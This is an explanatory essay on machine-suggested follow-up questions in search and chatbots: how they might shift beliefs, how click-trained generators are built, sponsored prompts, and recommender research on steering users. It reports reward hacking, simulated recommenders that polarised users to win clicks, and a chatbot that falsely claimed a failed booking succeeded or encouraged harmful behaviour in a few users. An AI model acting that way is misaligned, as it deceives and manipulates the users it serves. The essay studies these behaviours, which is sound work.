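# How machine-suggested follow-up questions shape what users go on to believe

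## What suggested questions are and how they could change beliefs

A suggested question is a query or question that a search engine or chatbot offers for the user to ask next. It may appear in the drop-down list under a search box as someone types, in a panel of related questions on a results page, on a button under a chatbot's answer, or in the last line of the answer itself. Companies present suggestions mostly as a convenience, but suggestions could also affect what people believe, because the question a person asks determines which answer they read, and a person can pick up an idea from a question they never ask. There is strong evidence that people click on suggestions, but much weaker evidence that suggestions change beliefs in ordinary use.

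Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "What is the prevnar vaccine? What does it protect you from?" A user typed exactly that in the study of health chatbots behind *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025). The answer explains that the vaccine protects against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes some cases of pneumonia and meningitis. Now add three hypothetical buttons below the answer:

- Who should get this vaccine?
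- Why does it cause so many side effects?
- Which kinds of pneumonia does it not prevent?

Each button leads to a different answer. The question about side effects also implies that there are many, even to people who read it without tapping it. None of the buttons is about how dangerous the disease is, which someone considering the vaccine might want to know.

### The forms in use and where they came from

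Autocomplete, the list of possible queries that a search engine shows while the user is typing, is the oldest form of suggested question in wide use today. Google released its autocomplete, Google Suggest, as an experiment on December 10, 2004. Gibbs (2004), the engineer who built it, recommended it in *I've got a suggestion* for saving typing and as "a playground to explore what others are searching about". According to SitePoint's *Google Launches Search Engine Suggestions*, Google added the feature to its toolbar, the Firefox search box and YouTube before adding it to the main search page. It began turning the feature on by default on the main page in late August 2008. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Suggest Becomes Search Default* (2008) listed easier phrasing, fewer spelling errors and fewer keystrokes as benefits.

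Google has since dropped the playground description. In a 2020 explanation of autocomplete, it described a tool for finishing "the query you already had in mind". The difference matters for belief because users may read different results if a suggestion shows them something they had not thought of, whereas completing a query they were already going to type only saves them a few seconds.

Related questions on a results page have always had the more exploratory purpose. Google introduced related searches around 2008, and in 2015 it added a box headed "People also ask", whose questions expand to show short answers. Since February 2017, clicking one question has loaded more of them (Search Engine Land, *Google’s ‘people also ask’ search feature officially gains dynamic loading*, 2017). Galvez (2017) explained the aim in *Improving Search and discovery on Google*, writing that people search partly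 to find information they "didn't even think to ask about".

Chatbots introduced suggested questions that a large language model writes to fit the conversation so far. Older systems picked from a finite pool of queries that earlier users had typed, as *From Clicks to Preference* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains. Microsoft's chat version of Bing was an early example of the newer kind, and Microsoft's *Prompts for communicators using the new AI-powered Bing* advised users to expect follow-up questions that would help narrow down an answer. Google announced the same kind of feature in May 2023. The demonstration in Google's *Supercharging Search with generative AI* began with a family choosing between Bryce Canyon and Arches national parks. Below the generated answer was the suggestion "How long to spend at Bryce Canyon with kids?", a reasonable question that concerned only one of the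 two parks.

A follow-up suggestion is a clickable question shown beside or below an answer. The chatbot that Yin and colleagues worked on at ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, shows three at a time in a fixed order. These suggestions are becoming harder to distinguish from autocomplete. In May 2026 Google announced a search box with AI-written suggestions that "go beyond autocomplete". According to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, more than one billion people a month use AI Mode, the company's conversational version of search.

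A closing offer, by contrast, is a question or proposal in the last lines of the answer itself, such as "Want me to compare the side effects?" The user can accept it with one word. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* reports that closing offers kept appearing after ChatGPT's setting for follow-up suggestions was switched off. Some of these offers read like advertisements. In March 2026 OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…" (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). OpenAI described a later default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, as asking fewer unnecessary follow-up questions.

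The newest form is a questionnaire. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Follow-Up Questionnaire Style*, reported that at the end of November 2026 Google was testing questions in AI Mode that users answer by picking from a list. The user answers a question here rather than asking one, but the choice still becomes their next input, and the list limits what they can easily enter. *Towards Better Health Conversations* suggests that who asks the questions affects what users type next. Users of a chatbot that sought context mostly replied with details about themselves, such as "I enjoy walking", while users of the baseline chatbot more often volunteered a new question or changed the subject. This comparison doesn't show what either group came to believe.

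### Four routes from a suggestion to a belief

Steering means changing the course of a user's inquiry, whether or not the change is intended or wrongful. Manipulation, a narrower term, means wrongful influence on beliefs or choices, though philosophers disagree about what makes influence wrongful. A suggestion can steer inquiry and affect belief in four ways.

The simplest way suggested questions can change beliefs is by influencing which information people read. A person who taps "Which kinds of pneumonia does it not prevent?" reads about the limits of the vaccine instead of about who should have it. If they would not otherwise have asked, this is a diverted question. Diversion can be useful. Google's *Bringing generative AI in Search to more people around the world* reported that people valued suggested follow-ups as examples of how to refine a search, and that they were trying queries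 they might never have thought possible. Google gave no figures and has reasons to report satisfied users, but the claim is plausible because novices often don't know what they could ask.

Unlike selection, presupposition can affect readers who never click. A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. For example, "Why does it cause so many side effects?" presupposes that the vaccine causes many, and a reader may absorb this while scrolling past. Experiments on leading questions measure this kind of effect. Presuppositions can inform as well as mislead. "Which kinds of pneumonia does it not prevent?" correctly presupposes that there are some, since viruses and other bacteria also cause pneumonia.

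Google, the largest search company, has rules to guard against autocomplete predictions influencing what people believe even when they don't click. On its autocomplete help page, Google says that predictions are not assertions of fact but that people might perceive them as such. It bars predictions about potentially hazardous health claims and predictions that users could read as claims about the integrity of an election. Since 2016 it has also had a policy on named individuals, meant to stop people forming an impression of someone from predictions alone. After a major news event, its systems may hold back a prediction so that autocomplete does not seem to confirm a rumour. These rules don't show how often predictions change anyone's mind.

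The mere presence of a suggestion can also shape belief. Someone who sees a question about a vaccine's side effects may infer that many other people are asking it, or that the subject must matter, and then conclude that something is wrong with the vaccine. Search records can be evidence of what people ask, and *Examining the Public's Most Frequently Asked Questions Regarding COVID-19 Vaccines* (Sajjadi, Shepard and colleagues, 2021) used search engine analytics to study this. But an autocomplete list is a poor measure of how often people ask a question. Google builds its predictions from real searches, then adjusts them for language, location, trending interest and the user's own history, and it warns against reading the list as a ranking of popularity. When a model generates the suggestion, the inference that many people are asking it may have no basis, because the model can write a question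 that nobody has ever asked and display it on a button that looks much the same as one based on real searches.

Finally, a series of suggestions could change beliefs. In Google's 2023 design, the context carries over from one question to the next, so after someone taps the side-effects question, the next suggestions are likely to follow from the answer about side effects. After four taps, the person may know a good deal about sore arms and fevers but nothing about how often pneumococcal disease kills. Every question and answer could be fair and accurate, so any fault would lie in what the series left out, which nobody would find by checking the suggestions one at a time. A series can also give a person a deeper understanding than they would have reached alone.

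In *Responsible epistemic technologies*, the philosophers Miller and Record treat autocomplete as a technology that shapes what people are in a position to know, and ask how to assign responsibility for that. The answer depends partly on how large the effects are.

### From clicks to changes in belief

The effect of a suggestion is the difference between what users believe after seeing it and what the same users would have believed without it. Averaged over everyone who sees the suggestion, that difference has two parts:

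*average belief change = direct effect of reading the suggestion + (share of users diverted × effect of the answer they get, compared with what they would otherwise have done)*

The direct effect reaches every reader and covers presupposition and what readers infer from a suggestion's presence. The part in brackets covers selection, and also a series if "the answer they get" includes everything the diverted user goes on to read.

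Suppose 100 people see the suggested question about side effects and 30 click it. Without the suggestion, 20 of those 30 would have asked about side effects themselves, and the other 10 would have stopped there. Suppose also that reading the answer changes each person's confidence in the vaccine by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and that reading the suggestion alone has no effect.

| Users who see the suggestion | Number | Change due to the suggestion |
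|---|---|---|
| Do not click | 70 | 0 points |
| Click, but would have asked anyway | 20 | 0 points |
| Click, and would not otherwise have asked | 10 | 5 points |

If 10 people out of 100 ask a question only because it was suggested, and each moves by 5 points, the average change across all 100 is 0.5 points. Another 20 click the suggestion and also move by 5 points, but they would have asked anyway, so the suggestion did not cause their change. Crediting it with all 30 clicks would give an average of 1.5 points, three times the actual effect.

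Click counts can also lead to an estimate that is too low, because they don't record the effect of merely reading the question. Even if that effect is weak for each reader, it can add up to more than a strong effect on the few whom the suggestion diverts. If the presupposition moves all 100 readers by one point, for example, the average shift is 1.5 points, two thirds of it from reading alone.

A suggestion's effect also depends on what people would have asked without it. If the ten diverted users would have asked some other question about the vaccine, and its answer would have moved them 3 points in the same direction, the suggestion adds only 2 points for each of them, or 0.2 on average. The person who asked about Prevnar in the health chatbot study went on to ask, "Can you reverse type 2 diabetes?" A suggestion that kept this person on vaccines might have taught them more about vaccines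 but left them without an answer about diabetes, and a survey of vaccine beliefs would not measure that loss. Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. If five of the diverted users gain 5 points and five lose 5, the mean change is zero even though all ten have changed their minds.

So a click is not a belief change, and we can learn little about the quantities in the rule from the usual statistics. Developers commonly report the click-through rate (CTR), the share of times that showing a suggestion, or a list of suggestions, leads to a click. Yin and colleagues trained their system to maximise CTR and raised it by 34% in A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two live versions of a product. In the example, this rise would take the clicks from 30 to about 40. The ten extra clicks could all come from people who would otherwise have typed the same question,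 in which case the suggestion has diverted nobody new. Clicks are also an unreliable sign of interest, because Yin and colleagues found that users tend to click whichever suggestion comes first.

Chat records have a similar gap. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, analysed about 825,000 turns, each a user's prompt and the reply to it, from 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories. In 18.3% of turns, users followed a direction the model had proposed, and in 24.6% they did not follow the one it had proposed. In the other 57.1%, the model had proposed nothing. Users therefore followed about 43% of the time when there was a proposal, which is a high rate, but the records cannot show how many would have gone the same way unprompted, or what they believed before and after.

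An experiment can measure both. Researchers would hide the suggestion from a random half of users and ask everyone the same questions about their beliefs afterwards. The difference between the two halves' average answers is the average belief change through all four routes combined. The difference between the proportions who ask about side effects is the diverted share, provided the suggestion discourages nobody from asking.

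A change in belief, even a well-measured one, is not necessarily harmful. Someone who thinks that Prevnar prevents every kind of pneumonia, and who taps the suggested question about the kinds it does not prevent, will probably lose some confidence in the vaccine and score lower on the 100-point scale, but will have a more accurate view of what it does. To tell whether a change is an improvement, researchers also need to measure how far the belief is from the best available evidence before and after.

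## How suggested questions are produced and what they are trained to achieve

ByteDance and the Chinese search company Baidu have published detailed accounts of how they train language models to write suggested questions. The three systems described below learn mainly from clicks. Their developers added rules against problems such as repetition and unsafe topics, but none measured what users believed after following a suggestion.

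### Retrieving old queries and writing new ones

The older way to produce a suggestion is to look up what other people have typed. Google explained in 2020 that when someone types "best star trek", its systems look for common queries that start the same way and offer "best star trek series" or "best star trek episodes". Recent interest can also matter, so a query about last night's game may appear even though more people usually search for the team. For long or unusual queries, the systems may predict only the next few words. Google now draws some of those words from patterns across the web as well as from past searches.

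Related-query systems use the order in which people search. If many people search for one thing and then another, the system suggests the second query to others who type the first. This works badly for rare queries, because the logs contain few examples of what people searched for next.

A language model isn't limited to suggesting past queries, so its developers have to decide what sort of question they want. Yin and colleagues, who built ByteDance's system, wanted suggestions that lead a conversation in a useful direction. They trace this idea to Rosset and colleagues. *Leading Conversational Search by Suggesting Useful Questions* (2020) introduced "conversation-leading" suggestions, which anticipate what a user will need rather than continue the user's last thought.

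In 2018, Google said autocomplete was meant to help people complete the searches they intended, "not to suggest new types of searches", according to 9to5Google's *Google expanding policies to reduce violent & hateful Search autocomplete predictions*. Conversation-leading suggestions have the opposite aim, since they are most valuable when they divert the user.

### How ByteDance trained its system

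A system in ByteDance's chatbot Cici writes three suggested questions after an answer. Yin and colleagues gave it one objective, to maximise the expected click-through rate, which is the probability that a user clicks any of the three, averaged over conversations. A click counts the same whether the user was about to ask that question or the suggestion diverted them from another, and nothing that happens after the click affects the objective.

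The developers had no clicks to learn from at first, so they launched with a prompted language model. The prompt contained the conversation so far, a request for three follow-up queries, and a list of rules. The rules excluded suggestions that were factually wrong, out of date or repetitive, or that asked for something the chatbot could not do. They also excluded statements that presumed to know what the user thought or felt. The company used this version while it collected users' clicks.

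Yin and colleagues next used fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a set of examples. A click on one suggestion reveals little about the quality of the other two, so they first trained a "teacher" model on individual suggestions that users had clicked. The teacher generated many candidates for each conversation, and the developers removed near-duplicates and grouped the rest into threes. They then trained the chatbot's suggestion model on 100,000 examples, which raised CTR by 25% over the prompted version. A simpler method, which treated all three suggestions as good whenever a user clicked one, raised it by only 11%.

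Imitation can only reproduce the kinds of suggestion that users have already clicked. To go beyond this, the developers trained a reward model, which predicts which outputs users prefer and whose scores guide the training of another model. They trained it on 950,000 pairs, each containing a suggestion that a user clicked and one that the same user ignored. Because users tend to click the first item regardless of what it says, the developers discarded all clicks on the first item. They paired each remaining click with a suggestion that had appeared higher in the list, since someone who skips the first suggestion to click the third probably prefers the third. This correction also discards clicks by people who really wanted the first suggestion.

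An ordinary reward model gives each suggestion a single score. Yin and colleagues used a Gaussian reward model, which gives it a bell-shaped range of possible scores, with an average μ and a spread σ. A large σ means that the model is unsure how much users will like the suggestion. The estimated probability that users prefer suggestion 1 to suggestion 2 is:

*P(1 preferred to 2) ≈ S[(μ₁ − μ₂) / √(1 + (π/8)(σ₁² + σ₂²))]*

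Here S is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Suppose the two average scores are 2 and 1. If both spreads are 1, the formula gives a 68% chance that users prefer the first suggestion. If both spreads are 3, the chance falls to 59%, because greater uncertainty moves the estimate towards 50%. The reward model picked the clicked suggestion in 67% of the pairs it had not seen. Its accuracy fell to 59% when the suggestions came from a newer version of the generator.

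The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes suggestions, receives a score for them and gradually shifts towards whatever scores well. The score combined the Gaussian model's prediction with several other signals. Automatic checks rewarded lists of exactly three suggestions, in the user's language, with no more than about 12 words each and little overlap in wording. Another check rewarded the generator for offering nothing in unsafe conversations. A separate language model marked down meaningless suggestions, and a general-purpose reward model added its own score. The developers also penalised text that the earlier model would have been unlikely to write. Without that penalty, the generator sometimes produced malformed, useless strings that scored highly, a failure known as reward hacking.

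Yin and colleagues compared the versions in live A/B tests over seven days, giving each version 5% of Cici's traffic. The full system's click-through rate was 34% higher in relative terms than the prompted version's, and most of that gain came from fine-tuning. The full system also correctly withheld suggestions in 90.5% of a set of unsafe conversations, up from 75.5%.

Yin and colleagues found that their reward model's scores depended heavily on wording. After one user asked for ten questions about computers, the suggestion "Make it more specific to a particular type of computer" scored 3.34, while "Can you focus on a particular type of computer?" scored 0.14. "Make it more engaging" scored well after almost any request. The researchers think these preferences partly reflect what users click. If so, some of the extra clicks may come from people asking the chatbot to polish text, which is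 unlikely to change what anyone believes.

### Baidu's two systems

*From Prompting to Alignment* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Baidu tested in its search assistant. The developers prompted the generator for queries that "users are most likely to click". They trained a small language model on 14 days of logs to predict the probability that a user would click each suggestion. They then used these predictions to train the generator through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two outputs. Here, the better output was the list of suggestions with more predicted clicks. They repeated the process with each improved generator until the predicted click-through rate stopped rising.

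The training used predicted clicks because real ones are noisy. For general follow-up suggestions, training directly on clicked and unclicked items changed the estimated click-through rate (CTR) by between −2% and 6%, while repeated direct preference optimization on predicted clicks more than doubled it. The gain in live use was smaller, at 63%, apparently because the predictor was less reliable for suggestions that differed from those in its training data. CTR also rose by 24% for buttons that refine a piece of writing and by 42% for a single query shown in the search box.

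The predictor was also biased towards longer queries, so Min and colleagues compared lists of similar length. The lists with the highest predicted CTR often contained several versions of the same question, so they used a larger model to filter out the repeats. They still used retrieval, showing the generator which queries people had typed after similar searches.

Their next paper, *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025), dealt mainly with repetition. For general suggestions, DPO on predicted clicks raised CTR by 60% but cut the diversity score from 85.6 to 65.7. The team then added a diversity term, which trains the model to prefer the more diverse of two lists with similar predicted CTRs. The full system restored diversity to 86.0 and raised CTR by 70%.

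Diversity has a narrow meaning here, however. A suggestion scores full marks if it differs from the user's question, from the answer already given and from the other suggestions. Three questions about three different side effects of a vaccine could all score full marks. In the paper's example, a 35-year-old interested in fitness asks how intermittent fasting affects metabolism, and the system suggests questions about insulin sensitivity, the best methods for beginners and preserving muscle. These are distinct and relevant, but none is about who should avoid fasting. The system also receives the user's age, interests and behavioural tags, so two people who ask the same question may get different suggestions.

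| | ByteDance | Baidu, April 2025 | Baidu, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in CTR for general suggestions | 34% | 63% | 70% |
| Starting point for that rise | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model, before click training | Fine-tuned model, before click training |
| Main quality controls in training | Length, language, overlap, safety, meaningless text | Length, near-duplicates | Diversity |
| Accuracy of the suggestion | Part of human scoring | Not measured | Not measured |
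| Balance between viewpoints | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Users' later beliefs | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The starting points differ, so the percentages don't show which system is best. ByteDance did more than Baidu to check accuracy. Its human scorers counted a suggestion as useless if it contained a verifiable error, which should rule out "Why does it cause so many side effects?" for a vaccine that demonstrably causes few. But the automatic checks used in reinforcement learning did not test for factual errors, so this training did little to discourage them directly.

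### Clicks as a sign of usefulness

Clicks have advantages as evidence of what people find useful. Users see the whole question before deciding whether to click, and nobody has to guess what they want, which seems to be hard. In Baidu's first study, fine-tuning on human-annotated examples clearly helped with the buttons for refining a piece of writing. For general suggestions and search-box queries, it had no real advantage over showing the model a few examples in its prompt, and Min and colleagues concluded that annotators and users want different things.

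Clicks rose along with human judgements of quality. Yin and colleagues had a language model count the useful suggestions in 100 test conversations, and six experts reviewed the counts. The fine-tuned version offered 39 more useful suggestions than the prompted version, and the full system offered 80 more, or 0.8 per conversation. If users clicked only because of catchy wording, we would not expect the two measures to improve together.

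But people click before they see the answer, so a misleading question and an informative one produce the same click data if they are equally tempting. The experts' scores don't correct for this, because the experts judged the suggested question and not what a user would learn from the reply.

Developers also can't learn from clicks about questions that a system never shows. If no button under an answer about the Prevnar vaccine mentions how dangerous the disease is, the logs won't show that the question was missing. Each training pair for ByteDance's reward model also required a click, so the model learned nothing from people who ignored all three suggestions.

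Some companies have other signals, such as how long people stay on a page, but Min and colleagues used only clicks because clicks are the most widely available signal. Their gains in click-through rate grew over the week of the test, which they took as a sign that users were having a better experience. That may be right, but more clicking is weak evidence for it, since people might also click more because they are curious or still looking for an answer. Yin and colleagues hope for a "virtuous cycle" in which better models generate better training data, though repeatedly training a system on its users' reactions may also reward it for changing those users.

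### What companies say about suggestions

Google has the most specific public rules. Besides restricting claims about health and election integrity, it bars autocomplete predictions that could be read as a position for or against a political figure or party, or as accusing a person or group of serious malevolent acts without well-established evidence. It may make exceptions, for example for educational, historical or artistic material. Automated systems try to block predictions that break the rules, and staff remove any that get through, along with close variations. Users can report predictions, but Google warns that it may not remove them.

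These rules address what a prediction conveys to someone who only reads it. The objectives of the click-trained systems don't include this. Google accepts that it will block some harmless predictions about named people because anyone can still type the full query. But the rules apply to each prediction separately, so they don't address what a list leaves out. They also cover only autocomplete, while Google's newer products offer follow-up questions too.

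OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave in general. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states an intention to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This allows closing offers that keep people talking if the extra time benefits them, though it is hard to tell when it does.

ChatGPT's closing offers tested that commitment in March 2026. OpenAI released a new version of its most-used model, describing it in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) as a response to user feedback about tone and conversational flow. Users then complained that its endings seemed designed to keep them engaged, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update*. OpenAI's update that month targeted phrases such as "I can tell you three things that…". The complaints don't show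 that OpenAI had trained the model to prolong conversations, because a model can also learn to end answers this way from ratings if people tend to prefer answers that offer more. Even with different phrasing, the offers may not raise the questions users most need to ask.

Anthropic keeps its chatbot Claude free of advertising, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity Rolls Back AI Ads to Prioritize User Experience*. OpenAI began testing ads in January 2026. Not selling ads removes one commercial reason to extend a conversation, but a company that sells subscriptions still benefits if people come back often enough to keep paying.

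### Paid suggestions

The AI search company Perplexity began testing "sponsored follow-up questions" in the United States in November 2024. The first advertisers included the job site Indeed and the grocery chain Whole Foods, according to Digital Trends' *Perplexity to start serving ads alongside AI answers*. Perplexity said that subscriptions alone did not bring in enough to share revenue with publishers. TechRound reports that the company promised to label the questions and to generate the answers itself, without letting brands write or edit them. An advertiser could still influence which answer the user went on to read.

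Perplexity's vice-president of business development, Ryan Foutty, argued that the format helped users work out what to ask next and said that 40% of users clicked on related questions, according to The Keyword's *Perplexity tests 'sponsored follow-up question' ads*. Advertisers paid according to how often the ads appeared, so they were paying for people to read the questions even if nobody clicked. The company's head of advertising, Taz Patel, wanted ads that were "truly incorporated into the user flow", according to AdExchanger's *A Peek Behind The Curtain At Perplexity's Nascent But Growing Ads Business*. Blending in makes an ad less annoying, but it can also make it harder to notice that a company paid for the question.

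Perplexity stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025, and by February 2026 it had phased out its ads and had no plans to bring them back. Executives said that even labelled ads could make people doubt the answers, as Goodwin reported in *Perplexity stops testing advertising*. In an Ipsos survey cited by EMARKETER, 63% of US adults said that ads in AI search results make them trust the results less. Trust may not have been the only reason for dropping ads, since EMARKETER also reported that Perplexity was struggling to make money from AI search.

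Amazon introduced sponsored prompts as a free trial in November 2025 and began charging US advertisers for each click on March 25, 2026, according to Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026). The prompts appear in search results and on product pages, and clicking one brings up an answer about the product. Amazon enrols existing campaigns automatically and generates the prompts from product pages, brand pages and campaign data. Sellers can pause a prompt, but Amazon's advertising console lists it only after a shopper has clicked it.

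In *Amazon Sponsored Products & Brands AI Prompts*, Kumar gives the example "What makes this coffee different from supermarket brands?" The question presupposes that the coffee is different, and Amazon builds the answer partly from the seller's product page. A shopper who clicks is therefore likely to read the seller's case for the product, even if every statement in it is true.

Amazon measured more of what happens after a click than the chatbot developers did. Almost a fifth of shoppers who use a prompt go on to ask more about the same brand, according to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). One type of ad also brings 6% more conversions (usually purchases) when it includes prompts. Amazon was promoting the format to advertisers and did not explain how it calculated the increase. If the figure is right, sponsored prompts change what some people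 buy, perhaps by changing their opinions of a product, or perhaps just by making it easier to find the details they need to decide.

Google can earn money from suggested questions without selling the suggestions, by placing ads in the answers. In October 2026 it announced labeled ads in answers to follow-up questions in AI Mode in the United States, as Sood (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*, found them running in early November. Google was also testing suggested refinements above its AI-written search summaries. Clicking one opens AI Mode instead of changing the original search, according to Schwartz's *Google AI Overviews Query Refinement Bubbles* (2026). Each follow-up question gives Google another answer in which it can place an ad, so the company has a financial reason to encourage follow-ups, although these reports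 contain no evidence that it chooses particular suggestions for their advertising value.

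## Recommender research on systems that learn to steer their users

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, articles or products to show each user. If its developers train it to get clicks, it can get more of them by becoming better at finding what people already want, or by changing what people want so that they click more. Researchers have studied the second possibility mostly in simulations, which show that, under certain assumptions, training can produce systems that steer their users. Experiments with real people have instead tested whether recommendations change opinions at all, and have found mostly small effects.

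### Satisfying preferences and changing them

Suppose a chatbot can show one of two suggestions under an answer about a vaccine. Users click suggestion A 20% of the time, and it doesn't affect how often they click later suggestions, which is also 20%. Users click suggestion B only 15% of the time, but clicking it raises their click rate on later suggestions to 30%. Those who ignore B stay at 20%.

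A system that counts only the immediate click should show A. If four more suggestions follow, the expected totals are:

*A: 0.20 + 4 × 0.20 = 1.00 clicks*

*B: 0.15 + 4 × (0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 1.01 clicks*

B loses 0.05 clicks at the start and gains 0.015 on each later suggestion, so it needs at least four later suggestions to come out ahead. With ten, it leads by 2.30 clicks to 2.20. Developers often use a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less and can erase this lead. If each step counts for 90% of the one before, B's gain over four suggestions falls to 0.046 clicks, less than its initial loss, so A comes out ahead.

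The totals don't show why B works. B might be "How do vaccines train the immune system?", and people who click it might find the answer so useful that they start to trust the suggestions. Or B might be "What are doctors not telling you about this vaccine?", and people might keep clicking because they are now worried. Both questions earn 1.01 clicks, but the first helps people find an interest, while the second creates a worry that later suggestions can increase. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system seems to serve people's wishes but has shaped those wishes to suit its own objectives.

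In real click records, the people who click B might be heavy clickers who would have clicked 30% of later suggestions even without seeing B. A company would have to assign suggestions at random to find out whether B changed them.

### Simulations in which training produced steering

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learning system will act on an incentive to change its users. The incentive is present whenever changing users would raise the system's score. It is hidden if the system does not act on it, perhaps because training rewards only the next click.

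They tested this with a simple game. Choosing to "cooperate" took half a point off a learner's current reward but added a full point to its next one. A learner trained only on its current reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner's own training still counted only the current reward, but in large populations the learners often cooperated because selection favoured those that were benefiting from their own earlier choices.

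Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender. Population-based training made the recommender better at predicting clicks, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. This extra change appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. The researchers had built the influence into the simulation by assuming that showing people an article always increases their interest in its topic. The result shows how selection can amplify such an influence, but not whether real news articles have it. The team also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that no learner could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

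Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, proposed a definition of "user tampering", in which a recommender system exploits its influence over users. A system does this if, in some situation, it makes different recommendations than it would have made had it been trained in a world where recommendations can't affect what users want.

Their simulation recommended 30 political articles in a row to each of five types of user. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. The researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward from each action. The recommender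 learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side a user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but made these users more partisan. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, mostly articles they already liked.

This strategy earned surprisingly little more than a simple rule that tried sources at random for ten recommendations, then stuck with whichever had the best click rate. Developers could therefore have avoided tampering while losing little reward, but repeated training runs kept producing it. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, although only the probability of a click changes in their simulated users. Real people can click on more partisan articles without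 believing them.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured the difference between satisfying users' preferences and changing them. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy. The researchers scored the items users chose against their preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

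| How the researchers trained the system | Score by current preferences | Score by starting preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| For immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| For long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| For long-run engagement, with a penalty for changing users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system trained for long-run engagement scored best when judged by users' current preferences, but what users ended up choosing had no value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-sighted system also changed users, though less. The penalty largely prevented the change but reduced the long-run system's engagement by about 30%, a loss a company might not accept. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting where changing users would benefit the system, because they made users with certain preferences more predictable.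 They note that not every real system will have this property.

If applied to beliefs, such a penalty would also count against a suggestion that corrected a mistake, because it measures how far people's beliefs move, regardless of whether they move towards the truth. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences compared with a baseline, which can depend on the context. These limits would have the same drawback if applied to factual beliefs.

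In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language-model chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the harmful behaviour the researchers found did not depend on long-term planning.

In one scenario, the chatbot's booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The second tactic is close to a closing offer because it uses a question to change what the user does next. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to divert users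 from booking. A filter that checks suggested questions for false statements could similarly miss questions that steer users.

Williams and colleagues also simulated therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to do so with those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change. The researchers argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward a chatbot in this way. That seems plausible, but language models played all the users, so we can't tell how large the minority is or how much its beliefs would change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India that separately measure how often a model uses manipulative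 techniques and how much participants' beliefs and behaviour change.

### Whether click-trained suggestions have the same incentive

Published systems for suggesting questions, including ByteDance's and Baidu's, are trained to maximise immediate clicks. The main objection to applying this research to them is that the incentive to change users may therefore have no influence on what they learn. However, companies also choose between versions of a system and retrain them, and either step can reintroduce that incentive.

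If each user kept the same version throughout ByteDance's week-long A/B tests, those tests counted later clicks as well as the first one. In the example with five suggestions, the version that starts with B has an average click-through rate of 20.2%, against 20.0% for A. A company that launches the winner would choose B, even if it had trained both versions only to get the next click. Choosing versions by retention (how many users come back) would favour B more strongly if the people it changed also returned more often. The company's choice has the same role as the selection of learners in Krueger and colleagues' game.

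Retraining can have a similar effect. Suppose one group of users sees only A-type suggestions, another sees only B-type suggestions, and anyone who has clicked a B-type suggestion has a 30% chance of clicking each later one. B's click rate starts at 15%, rises as more people make their first click, and averages 20.3% over seven suggestions. A model retrained on these records, without data on what users had seen before, would learn that B-type suggestions get more clicks. Krueger and colleagues saw a related error in Q-learning. In three of five runs, a learner trained only on current rewards kept cooperating without selection between learners, because it credited its current action with rewards earned by its previous one.

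Some companies pursue long-run engagement openly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest uses to encourage people to stay engaged longer within a session and to use the site for more than their established interests. These rewards improved measures of engagement and retention in A/B tests. Pinterest recommends images and other posts, but a chatbot company could use the same kind of reward to train a model that suggests follow-up questions.

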